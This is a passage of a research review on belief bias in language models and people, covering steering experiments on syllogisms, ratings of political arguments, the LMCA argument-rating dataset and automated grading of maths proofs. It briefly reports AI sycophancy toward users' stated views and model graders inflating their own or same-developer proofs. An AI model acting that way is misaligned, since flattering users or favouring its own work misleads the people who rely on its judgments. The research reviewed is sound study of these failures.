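Reasoning before answering reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, including Qwen2.5-32B, where it fell from 0.348 to 0.096. In the exception, Qwen3-32B, it stayed at 0.063. If the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions causes the bias, the overlap should have shrunk too, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference across the models in the directions' similarity with and without reasoning (p = 0.625). Plausibility vectors could also still flip the models' verdicts.

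With reasoning, plausible conclusions were nearly as common among the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called invalid (49%) as among those it called valid (53%). The overlap still persisted, so biased sorting cannot fully explain it.

But it doesn't explain why bias fell. In plots of the activations without reasoning, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small shift caused by plausibility could change the verdict. With reasoning, they formed tighter groups further from the boundary. Plausibility might therefore shift the activations as much as before but change fewer verdicts, though nobody has measured whether it does.

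Testing this would require tracking both directions through the written reasoning, which is difficult. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that linear classifiers applied to single tokens in a chain of thought distinguished truth from falsehood with only about 55% accuracy. Using whole sentences raised this to over 69%, but the signal was still mixed with the style of reasoning.

### How a small model completes a syllogism

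Finding a direction shows where a network represents information, but not how the network uses it. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced the steps by which GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019, completes a syllogism. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to C than to B as the next word.

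To find which components matter, the researchers ran the model on an intact argument and on a broken one, in which a new letter replaced the second B. They then copied activations from the intact run into the broken run, one component at a time, to see which ones restored the right answer. Early on, the model tends to repeat the first premise and answer B. Several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, then detect that B occurs twice. Another head suppresses B, and later ones carry C to the end of the sentence. The model reaches the right answer by suppressing a wrong one, and nothing in the process resembles a rule of logic.

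When the arguments used letters in place of words, this circuit alone was enough to restore the model's full performance. When they used real words, performance largely recovered if the premises were true, but not if they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit still lowered performance on arguments with false premises, but other attention heads, apparently carrying knowledge about the words, were also affecting the answer.

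A further test supports this. The choice between "blond" and "people" should not depend on whether the argument is about pilots or someone else. When the experimenters swapped the subject, the model's preference barely changed on average if the arguments used letters. If they used words, it fell by about three times its original size, though the change varied widely from item to item.

Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in other models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, with more heads contributing in the larger ones. However, their task covers only half of belief bias, because every argument was valid and the model never had to reject a plausible conclusion that did not follow.

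### Subtracting one task from the other

If the two directions overlap, moving the activations away from plausibility might reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on the plausibility task from its average activations on the validity task. They multiplied this task-difference vector by 1.5 and added it to a single layer while the model judged syllogisms without reasoning. They picked the layer for each model by how well it worked.

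The last two columns of the table below can be calculated from the others. The paper's accuracy is the average of the four cells, and the content effect is the gap between congruent and incongruent items.

| Model and condition | Accuracy | Content effect | Congruent items | Incongruent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 81.6% | 0.348 | 99% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, steered | 82.2% | 0.072 | 86% | 79% |
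| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 94.6% | 0.096 | 99% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 86.5% | 0.213 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B, steered | 96.7% | 0.043 | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 98.5% | 0.017 | 99% | 98% |

Steering removed most of Qwen2.5-32B's bias but barely improved its overall accuracy, because a gain of about 14 points on incongruent items was nearly offset by a loss of about 13 on congruent ones. Chain of thought left slightly more bias than steering did, but far fewer errors.

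Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both kinds of item, but its steered accuracy needs checking. The paper's main results give exactly the same figure, 96.70%, for this model with chain of thought, while the appendix gives 98.47%. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. (For Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, the table uses the appendix figures because they are consistent with each other. In the main results, this model's content effect does not match the four accuracies beside it.)

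### Steering towards correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, generated over 16,000 syllogisms from a database of word meanings and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their steering vector was the average activation when a model answered correctly minus the average when it answered wrongly. They added it at strengths from −3 to 3 and reported the best setting for each model.

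With no worked examples in the prompt, the smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%. No other model gained as much, and Gemma 2 9B lost two points, though its content effect fell. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B did no better at any intervention strength than with no intervention. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 1.5B gained the most, rising from 52% to 73%.

This study measures the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A judge who goes entirely by plausibility scores 50, and so does one who calls every argument valid. A lower score can therefore mean less belief bias or just less response bias.

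The second possibility is plausible here, because the vector largely controlled how readily the models answered "valid". Negative strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. In several models the best strength was negative, which pushed the activations towards those of wrong answers.

This suggested a remedy for the two models that had not improved. The researchers stored activations from training arguments with the right answers. For each new argument, their method (K-CAST) finds the nearest stored activations, checks whether most came from valid or invalid arguments, and steers the model in the matching direction. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93% in Llama 3.2 3B, which is the gain of "up to 15 points" in the paper's summary. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B stayed at 85%.

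Llama's gain shows that its activations contained better information about validity than its answers did. But the nearest neighbours are a classifier trained on the correct labels, and the steering pushes the model towards that classifier's prediction, so it would be an overstatement to say that the model reasons better.

Steering transferred poorly to other tasks. On ProntoQA, a true-or-false test of longer deductions, the steered Llama 3.2 1B rose from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, all close to guessing. Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. On Rulebreakers, which includes cases where formal logic and sensible inference lead to different conclusions, two of these three models got worse and the third did not change.

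### Steering in ten languages

If a validity direction represents logic, it should work in any language. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, trained steering methods on English syllogisms and tested them in English and nine other languages, including German and Telugu. A linear classifier, or probe, predicts from the activations whether the argument is valid. The simplest method then moves the activations towards the average for the predicted class.

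| Model | English: unsteered | English: probe | English: steered | Other languages: unsteered | Other languages: probe | Other languages: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 97% | 97% | 65% | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 97% | 90% | 67% | 92% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 93% | 92% | 60% | 81% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 92% | 87% | 58% | 83% | 77% |

The probe transferred well, which is good evidence that these models encode something about a syllogism's form similarly across languages. Steering brought the models closer to the probe's accuracy but never above it. Maraia and colleagues report that when the probe was right, the steered models were right 97% to 100% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's English results, where steered accuracy was seven points below the probe's. Rewording the English syllogisms lowered the steered Qwen model's accuracy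 by nine points.

More elaborate methods steer each argument's activations toward those it would have if letters replaced its words. These failed on Llama even in English. A later version in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* worked on all six models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between congruent and incongruent items. Steering raised the average score from 58 to 97 in English, from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Fine-tuning the models on syllogisms worked about as well in English.

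In English, steering raised all six models' accuracy above their accuracy on the letter versions, by 4% to 17%, which suggests that the method does more than strip out content. The steering network probably also learned which arguments were valid, because its training paired each argument with a letter version that had the same validity and that the model had judged correctly. The steered models lost accuracy on general exam questions, particularly in factual subjects such as geography, though users could switch the steering off for such questions.

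### Why the two might overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write are also sound, because few writers reason carefully from premises they think are false. When valid arguments for false conclusions are rare in the data, training does little to make a model represent validity and truth separately.

This is a reasonable guess, and the GPT-2 results fit part of it. GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, but its knowledge of the world still interfered with its inferences, so training on ordinary text seems to be enough to produce some interference. The near-zero bias scores of the raw models that Itzhak and colleagues tested are evidence against this, but those models may have been too poor at the task to show a bias.

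The conjectured shortage of valid arguments for false conclusions would explain why a model rejects such arguments. It would not by itself explain why the model accepts bad arguments for true conclusions, which are common in ordinary text. That error may have more to do with how seldom people point out flaws in arguments whose conclusions they share. Everyday usage could also contribute, since people usually say "a valid point" to mean a good or true one.

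These explanations would all produce the same overlap in a finished model. Telling them apart would require training models on text with different proportions of valid arguments for false conclusions and seeing whether the overlap changes. Fine-tuning on syllogisms with invented words can reduce the bias, but this does not show where the bias came from.

### What small open models cannot show

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work on closed models because it requires access to the activations. The developers of those models could, but they would learn little from syllogisms, because the strongest models make almost no errors on them and so have almost no content effect to explain.

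A direction found with simple sentences may not carry over to harder ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that was nearly perfect on these statements misclassified nearly all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so it had learned something about the wording. Probes also became less reliable when checking a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic, and asking the model to assess correctness changed the directions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that telling a model to lie rotates its truth direction in the middle layers. A proof or a philosophical argument takes many more steps than a syllogism, so a model may have no single validity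 direction for such long arguments.

In the Qwen and Gemma models, the validity and plausibility directions overlapped about as much when reasoning had removed most of the bias as when the bias was strong. Finding the same overlap in a frontier model would therefore not show that its verdicts are biased. A model could also have a low content effect on syllogisms without representing validity and plausibility separately.

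## Arguments that cannot be checked by logic

Logic can determine whether a syllogism is valid, but it can rarely settle arguments about politics, morality and philosophy. Evidence about gun deaths can strengthen or weaken a case for gun control, but it never makes the conclusion certain, so every such argument is invalid by the standard of the earlier experiments. These arguments have to be judged by how much support their reasons give, and careful readers can disagree about that.

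Agreement and quality are much harder to separate when logic can't settle whether an argument is good. In a syllogism experiment, people can take the premises as given and ignore what they know about the subject. Someone reading that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of comparable rich countries has to decide whether the figure is credible, whether guns explain it and what it leaves out. They will use the same knowledge that gave them their opinion on gun control. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) note in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* that letting prior beliefs affect a rating is not necessarily irrational, and that under one well-known Bayesian model of argument, they should.

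Without an answer key, researchers need a substitute. Some write arguments that are good or bad by design, and others rely on expert ratings.

### How people rate political arguments

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, took the first approach in three experiments published in the journal *Cognition*. Americans said how true they thought eight political claims were, then rated the quality of an argument about each (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. A second experiment found the same pattern when half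 the participants rated the arguments before giving their opinions, so answering the opinion questions first had not caused the effect.

An earlier conference paper with a similar design, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), gives fuller figures. In it, 152 Americans rated eight claims on a seven-point scale, then rated one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Half the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it. The bad arguments either relied on an endorsement, such as Joe Biden's support for legal abortion, or were inconsistent, with a point against the conclusion placed between two points for it.

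Each step on the belief scale changed the quality rating by about a third of a point, or 1.95 points across all six steps. The table compares this with the effect of argument quality and adds the 2025 study, which had 112 participants and whose bad arguments were all inconsistent.

| Study and comparison | Effect of belief, end to end | Effect of quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues, good v. authority | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
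| Deans-Browne and colleagues, good v. inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, good v. inconsistent | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The ratio depends heavily on which bad arguments the experimenters chose. If they had used worse ones, quality would have mattered more. The belief effect also compares people at opposite extremes, and most disagreements are milder. So belief mattered more than quality with these materials, but this is not a general law. The more reliable finding is that belief had a large effect even though the 2025 study told people to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

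In the *Cognition* experiments, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments on each topic used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. This is good evidence that opinion affected the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings were mistaken. Judging a mixed argument requires weighing its points, and people on different sides weigh them differently. For example, someone who cares more about bodily autonomy than about the value of a foetus's life will think that the same mixed considerations support legal abortion on balance.

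*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration. But none of these comparisons assigned people their opinions at random. Someone may support a policy because they already know the good arguments for it, and rate those arguments highly for the same reason. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step is to change people's beliefs directly.

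The old dispute about syllogisms, over whether belief makes people reason worse or only lowers their standard for accepting an argument, also arises here. In the 2024 and 2025 data, agreement raised the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, which suggests a lower standard. But when Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, reduced the ratings to two categories and used signal detection theory, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They suggest that the two methods disagree because they assume different shapes for the relationship, as happened with the straight lines and curves fitted to syllogism data.

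It is also unclear how belief affects the rating. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suspected that when people agree with an argument, they recall related knowledge and mistake it for part of the argument. If so, they should also falsely remember reading supporting points that the argument did not contain. A surprise memory test gave this idea little support, because belief did not affect memory in the same way for all the arguments.

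### Models and the side they take

The equivalent test for a language model would keep an argument fixed, change only whether the model agrees with the conclusion, and compare the ratings. This should be easier than with people, since a developer can assign a model a political persona or tell it what the user thinks. But there is little evidence, because most of the experiments measure which side a model takes rather than how it rates the quality of arguments.

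The closest match is a 2023 study in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, then mostly at Anthropic, asked AI assistants for feedback on arguments and varied what the user said about them. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the argument and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Since the argument did not change, its quality cannot explain the difference. The result shows sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It does not show whether a model's own opinion of a conclusion affects its judgment of the argument, because a sycophantic model can praise an argument whose conclusion it would reject if asked.

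*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates these influences more carefully than earlier work by varying whether users disclose a political identity, whether they state an opinion and whether the model has a persona of its own. However, it measures the shift in the model's political stance, not how the model rates an argument.

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer, because only some of its political messages used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas polarised the models' endorsements. Models with a left-leaning persona endorsed messages that used the techniques less than messages that did not, while a right-leaning persona almost removed this difference. The persona may have changed how strongly the models penalised manipulative rhetoric. But endorsement combines agreement with a message and approval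 of how it argues, and a study of belief bias has to separate the two.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, collected ratings of argument strength. They tested ten models on four studies of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants. In one of the original studies, people read arguments about oil drilling and about a bill to help young immigrants. When the text described the political parties as polarised on the issue, people rated the arguments for their own party's side as stronger. The models received the same cues but were not assigned a persona.

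The models' ratings did not follow the human pattern closely. Pate and colleagues compared models and people across the experimental conditions using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For the gap between ratings of arguments for and against, tau ranged from 0.23 to 0.52 in the drilling and immigration study, and from −0.08 to 0.18 in a study of tax cuts and student funding. Only the first of these studies produced any statistically significant correlations.

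Pate and colleagues also checked whether each model's opinion of a policy correlated with its ratings of the arguments for it. In people the correlation was 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. In models it was lower, from 0.19 to 0.77, which they treat as a sign of inconsistency. It could equally be a virtue, because a judge who kept agreement and quality apart would sometimes rate an argument highly and still oppose the policy. But some conditions used stronger arguments than others, and those should have moved a sensible reader's opinion, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the models were impartial or erratic.

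Most of the models were small or old, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared in all four studies. More importantly, the experiment varied the cues around an argument but not whether the model agreed with its conclusion. A model that ignores party cues could still be harsh on every argument for a conclusion it thinks false.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the debating model's prior beliefs. This is evidence against belief bias in the judge only if the judge shared the debater's beliefs.

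### What judges notice and what they weigh

A judge's opinion may affect how it weighs the points in an argument, so it helps to know how stable those weights are. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to compare pairs of answers to the same question, using 50,013 pairs in all. Each model picked an overall winner and, in separate questions, said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

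The judges agreed about the attributes far more than about the winners. Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two models that were badly swayed by the order of the answers. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans should win, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it includes only comparisons on which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order was swapped, which removes many of the close calls.

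To see what each judge cared about, Cao and colleagues predicted its choice of winner from its attribute judgements:

probability of choosing answer A ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer the judge thought had more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a general bias towards one answer, and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61, but were stable within each judge, with a split-half reliability above 0.91. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Fitting new weights to a set of reference labels, without changing the attribute judgements, raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

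Judges differ in their standards, and each applies its own fairly consistently on average. But a judge may still use different weights depending on whether it likes the conclusion. A biased judge might reward clear writing in an argument it agrees with and demand evidence from one it doesn't, and a single set of average weights would hide this.

Judges that chose different winners agreed on harmfulness 92% of the time, but their agreement on other attributes was closer to the 50% expected by chance: 64% on factual accuracy, 66% on whether the final answer was correct and 68% on the quality of the strategy. Breaking a verdict into parts therefore removes much of the disagreement but leaves a good deal on questions of truth, where a judge's own beliefs can influence the verdict most.

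### Rating objections to a disputed position

The largest body of expert ratings in this area is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that people can judge an argument without settling the question it is about. For example, nobody has established whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but both its defenders and its critics can see that it has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness. They can also see that this objection is solid but not very central, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if the defender has claimed only that the theory works in finite cases.

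LMCA therefore uses ratings of objections to a particular text. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, on topics including philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI. Emery Cooper, the main rater, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Because there are only 679 more ratings than arguments, at least 782 arguments, more than half, have just one rating.

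Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the argument refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the argument is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can pin down its meaning, after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing (0 is best) |
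| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point instead of raising several |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the argument refutes the position. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who was fully convinced of the position should now be 75% convinced. Raters keep the two criteria separate but compare only the product, because it is often unclear whether an argument fails to refute an important claim or refutes an unimportant one. Raters start the overall score from this product, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

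Several rules in the rubric reduce the influence of raters' own conclusions. Raters have to imagine that they had found the position compelling, and they can't mark an objection down because they already knew it. Bare disagreement scores low, and an appeal to what most philosophers think adds no strength. Other rules depend on the rater's beliefs. Raters score the correctness of an uncertain claim by how likely they think it is to be true. When an argument relies on an intuition, they consider both their own reaction and their guess at what most people would feel.

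In one example from the dataset, raters scored objections to a position that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". The position is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the statement about what she believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a report of a belief is an ordinary factual statement. Another objection is that the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, since that premise also endorses her moral beliefs. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

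Both objections conclude that the derivation fails, so a judge who went by the conclusion alone could not tell them apart. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad objection 0.9. A judge who agreed with the conclusion and did not examine the argument would be expected to give that score, but carelessness would produce it too. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought.

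### How closely the experts and the models agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between them, written here as Δ:

distance = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the reference rater gives an argument less than 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight. On 209 arguments from an earlier release of 951, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139. The average difference was 0.151 and 0.159 for two other raters, and 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

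For a stricter check, four to six people independently rated up to 52 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169. The earlier figures are a better measure of independent agreement because the raters had not yet tried to persuade one another.

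Most of the large disagreements came from raters reading a text differently, and three remained after discussion. One was about an objection to the argument that poverty does not reduce freedom because nobody is interfering with the poor. The objection is that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs, but not if they were born without them. Cooper gave the objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper and colleagues admit that the intuitions people find compelling are often closely related to the conclusions they hold.

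Cooper and colleagues also scored models on ranking objections to the same position. Each pair a model puts in the wrong order adds to its error, in proportion to how far apart the human scores are. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.173 for random answers. Turning on extra reasoning made little difference, improving some models and worsening others. With syllogisms, by contrast, reasoning before answering removed much of the bias. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to ranking objections.

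LMCA scores now use a simpler measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, a model that judged every argument as well as possible would score only about 85.

LMCA also makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another, and 20% from DTBench, a set of decision theory questions. With a ceiling of 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the best possible index score is about 91. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Redwood built the index in collaboration with Anthropic. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected LMCA scores to start nearing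 their ceiling in about a year.

The index is a poor guide to how well a model judges arguments, since a model with full marks on the two smaller tests could reach 73.6 with an LMCA score of only 56. Even a high LMCA score does not guarantee that a model judges arguments well. In the earlier release, a judge could do well by recognising the style of the long objections, because those the researchers wrote were almost always strong and those written by models were disproportionately weak.

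### What agreement with one rater can show

A high LMCA score shows that a model rates arguments much as Cooper does, but both could still be influenced by whether they agree with the conclusions. Suppose a rater's scores were the quality of each argument plus half the rater's agreement with its conclusion, and that quality and agreement had equal variance and were uncorrelated. A perfectly impartial judge would then have a correlation of 0.89 with the rater, while a judge with the same opinions and the same bias would have a correlation of 1. The benchmark would rank the biased judge higher, and a model fine-tuned on such ratings would learn the rater's opinions along with the rater's standards.

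Additional raters solve this only if their opinions differ. Cooper and colleagues report one case in which people who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct largely agreed, after discussion, on how strong the objection was. This is encouraging because it fits the dataset's premise, but it is only one case. They also found that clashing intuitions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. But opinions that all the raters share can affect the scores without causing any disagreement, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Some outside users rely on a single reference rater, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did when it scored models on 747 human-written objections.

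The older ranking measure gives some protection that the current correlation lacks. If a rater is generous to every objection to utilitarianism, the objections' scores all rise together, which leaves their order unchanged but affects a correlation calculated across positions. Ranking doesn't remove the problem entirely, because two objections to the same position can rely on different controversial claims, and the rater may accept only one of them.

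A direct check would be to record each rater's opinion of a position before showing them the objections to it. If raters with opposite opinions scored the objections similarly, that would be much better evidence of independence than a model's agreement with any one rater.

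## Grading solutions and proofs when the answer is already known

In mathematics, unlike philosophy, whether a step follows usually has a definite answer. But graders often know what result a solution should reach, and a solution can reach it through a wrong step. A grader who sees the expected number on the last line may stop looking for mistakes, much as someone might call a syllogism valid because its conclusion is true.

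### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a student has to add up the even numbers from 2 to 20. There are ten of them and their average is 11, so the answer is 110. The student writes:

1. There are (20 + 2) ÷ 2 = 11 numbers.
2. Their average is 20 ÷ 2 = 10.
3. So the sum is 11 × 10 = 110.

A grader who considers only validity reports that the multiplication in step 3 is fine but steps 1 and 2 are wrong, so the solution doesn't establish its answer. A grader led by the answer reports that 110 is correct and gives full marks.

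A grader who can't count even numbers would also give full marks. To tell these two graders apart, an experimenter has to keep step 1 the same and change what comes after it.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1 wrong** | 11 × 10 = 110 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| **Step 1 right** | 10 × 11 = 110 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

The grader who can't count accepts the false step 1 in both versions. The grader led by the answer accepts it when the total is 110 and rejects it when the total is 121. The bottom row is needed to catch a grader who blames step 1 whenever the total is wrong. The syllogism experiments use the same four-cell design, but they vary the conclusion's plausibility instead of the final answer. None of the benchmarks below tests the same step in all four cells, so they are better at showing how often graders miss errors than why.

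### How often right answers hide errors

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models, picking equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. They then asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first wrong step in each. Up to five people marked each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed.

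| Source of problems | Solutions with the right answer | Share containing an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (mostly competition problems) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

On the hardest problems, then, about half of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. The exact shares of flawed solutions depend on which solutions were discarded and on the annotators' judgment. Zheng and colleagues gave annotators the reference solutions because they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. If knowing the answer made the annotators lenient, the true shares are higher.

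The benchmark scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it has to find the first error, and its accuracy on flawless ones. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9. These scores don't separate flawed solutions with right answers from those with wrong answers. In Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions had the right answer, so a grader could miss all of those and still catch about two thirds of the flawed solutions.

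In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked separately at solutions with right answers. They had models answer 2,500 college-level science and engineering problems and found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. In their example, a model uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to calculate the area of a circle of radius 2 and gets 4π, which is also the correct area. Eighteen experts labelled the 2,530 solutions in the final benchmark. The eight graders that Wang and colleagues compared did badly on solutions with a right answer and a flawed derivation.

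| Grader | Flawed derivations caught |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 5% |
| Sci-Verifier | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% |

These figures overstate the models' weaknesses. CompassVerifier and Sci-Verifier are specialised models for checking whether a final answer matches the key, and they ran in their usual way, so accepting a flawed derivation was close to what they were trained to do. For GPT-OSS-120B, a score near half was expected because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which it had given mixed verdicts in eight attempts. The general-purpose models were also instructed to presume that a derivation was correct unless they found a definite error. Stronger models did well on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5 correctly judged 88% of the solutions when it could reason first.

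### Grading whole proofs

Many olympiad problems state the conclusion and ask for a proof. Every completed attempt ends with the right conclusion, so a grader can't use it to tell a good proof from a bad one. A bad proof resembles an invalid syllogism with a plausible conclusion, the kind that people found hardest to reject.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had 11 models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each. Four experts, two for each problem, gave the models an average of 4.6 points out of 42. Three models then graded the same attempts using a verified solution and a marking scheme. On average, o4-mini gave 9.4 points, Claude 3.7 gave 17.5 and o3-mini gave 18.7. In the worst case, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points when the experts had given them 0.9. Its successor o4-mini graded much more like the experts but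 favoured proofs by OpenAI's models, so some of its errors depended on who wrote the proof.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs graded by human experts. The model sees only the problem and the proof, and must choose one of four grades that are about equally common. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A separate grader also saw a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.93 or higher. But averaging over 30 problems hides mistakes on individual proofs. The grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions.

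A reference solution seems to help most when the grader only has to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that pass/fail grading of the same 1,000 proofs didn't require a strong model. Assigning partial credit is harder. In *RefGrader*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions but struggled to decide how many points they deserved.

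Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions so that each should lose a chosen number of points. They measured agreement on the resulting 48 proofs with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The kappa between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. Some models were too generous and others too strict. With the reference, Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on a seven-point scale, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave slightly too few.

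The same paper includes a nearly direct test of whether seeing the answer makes a grader lenient. Two Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched off graded flawed machine-written proofs, both with and without the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Model | Average error without reference | Average error with reference |
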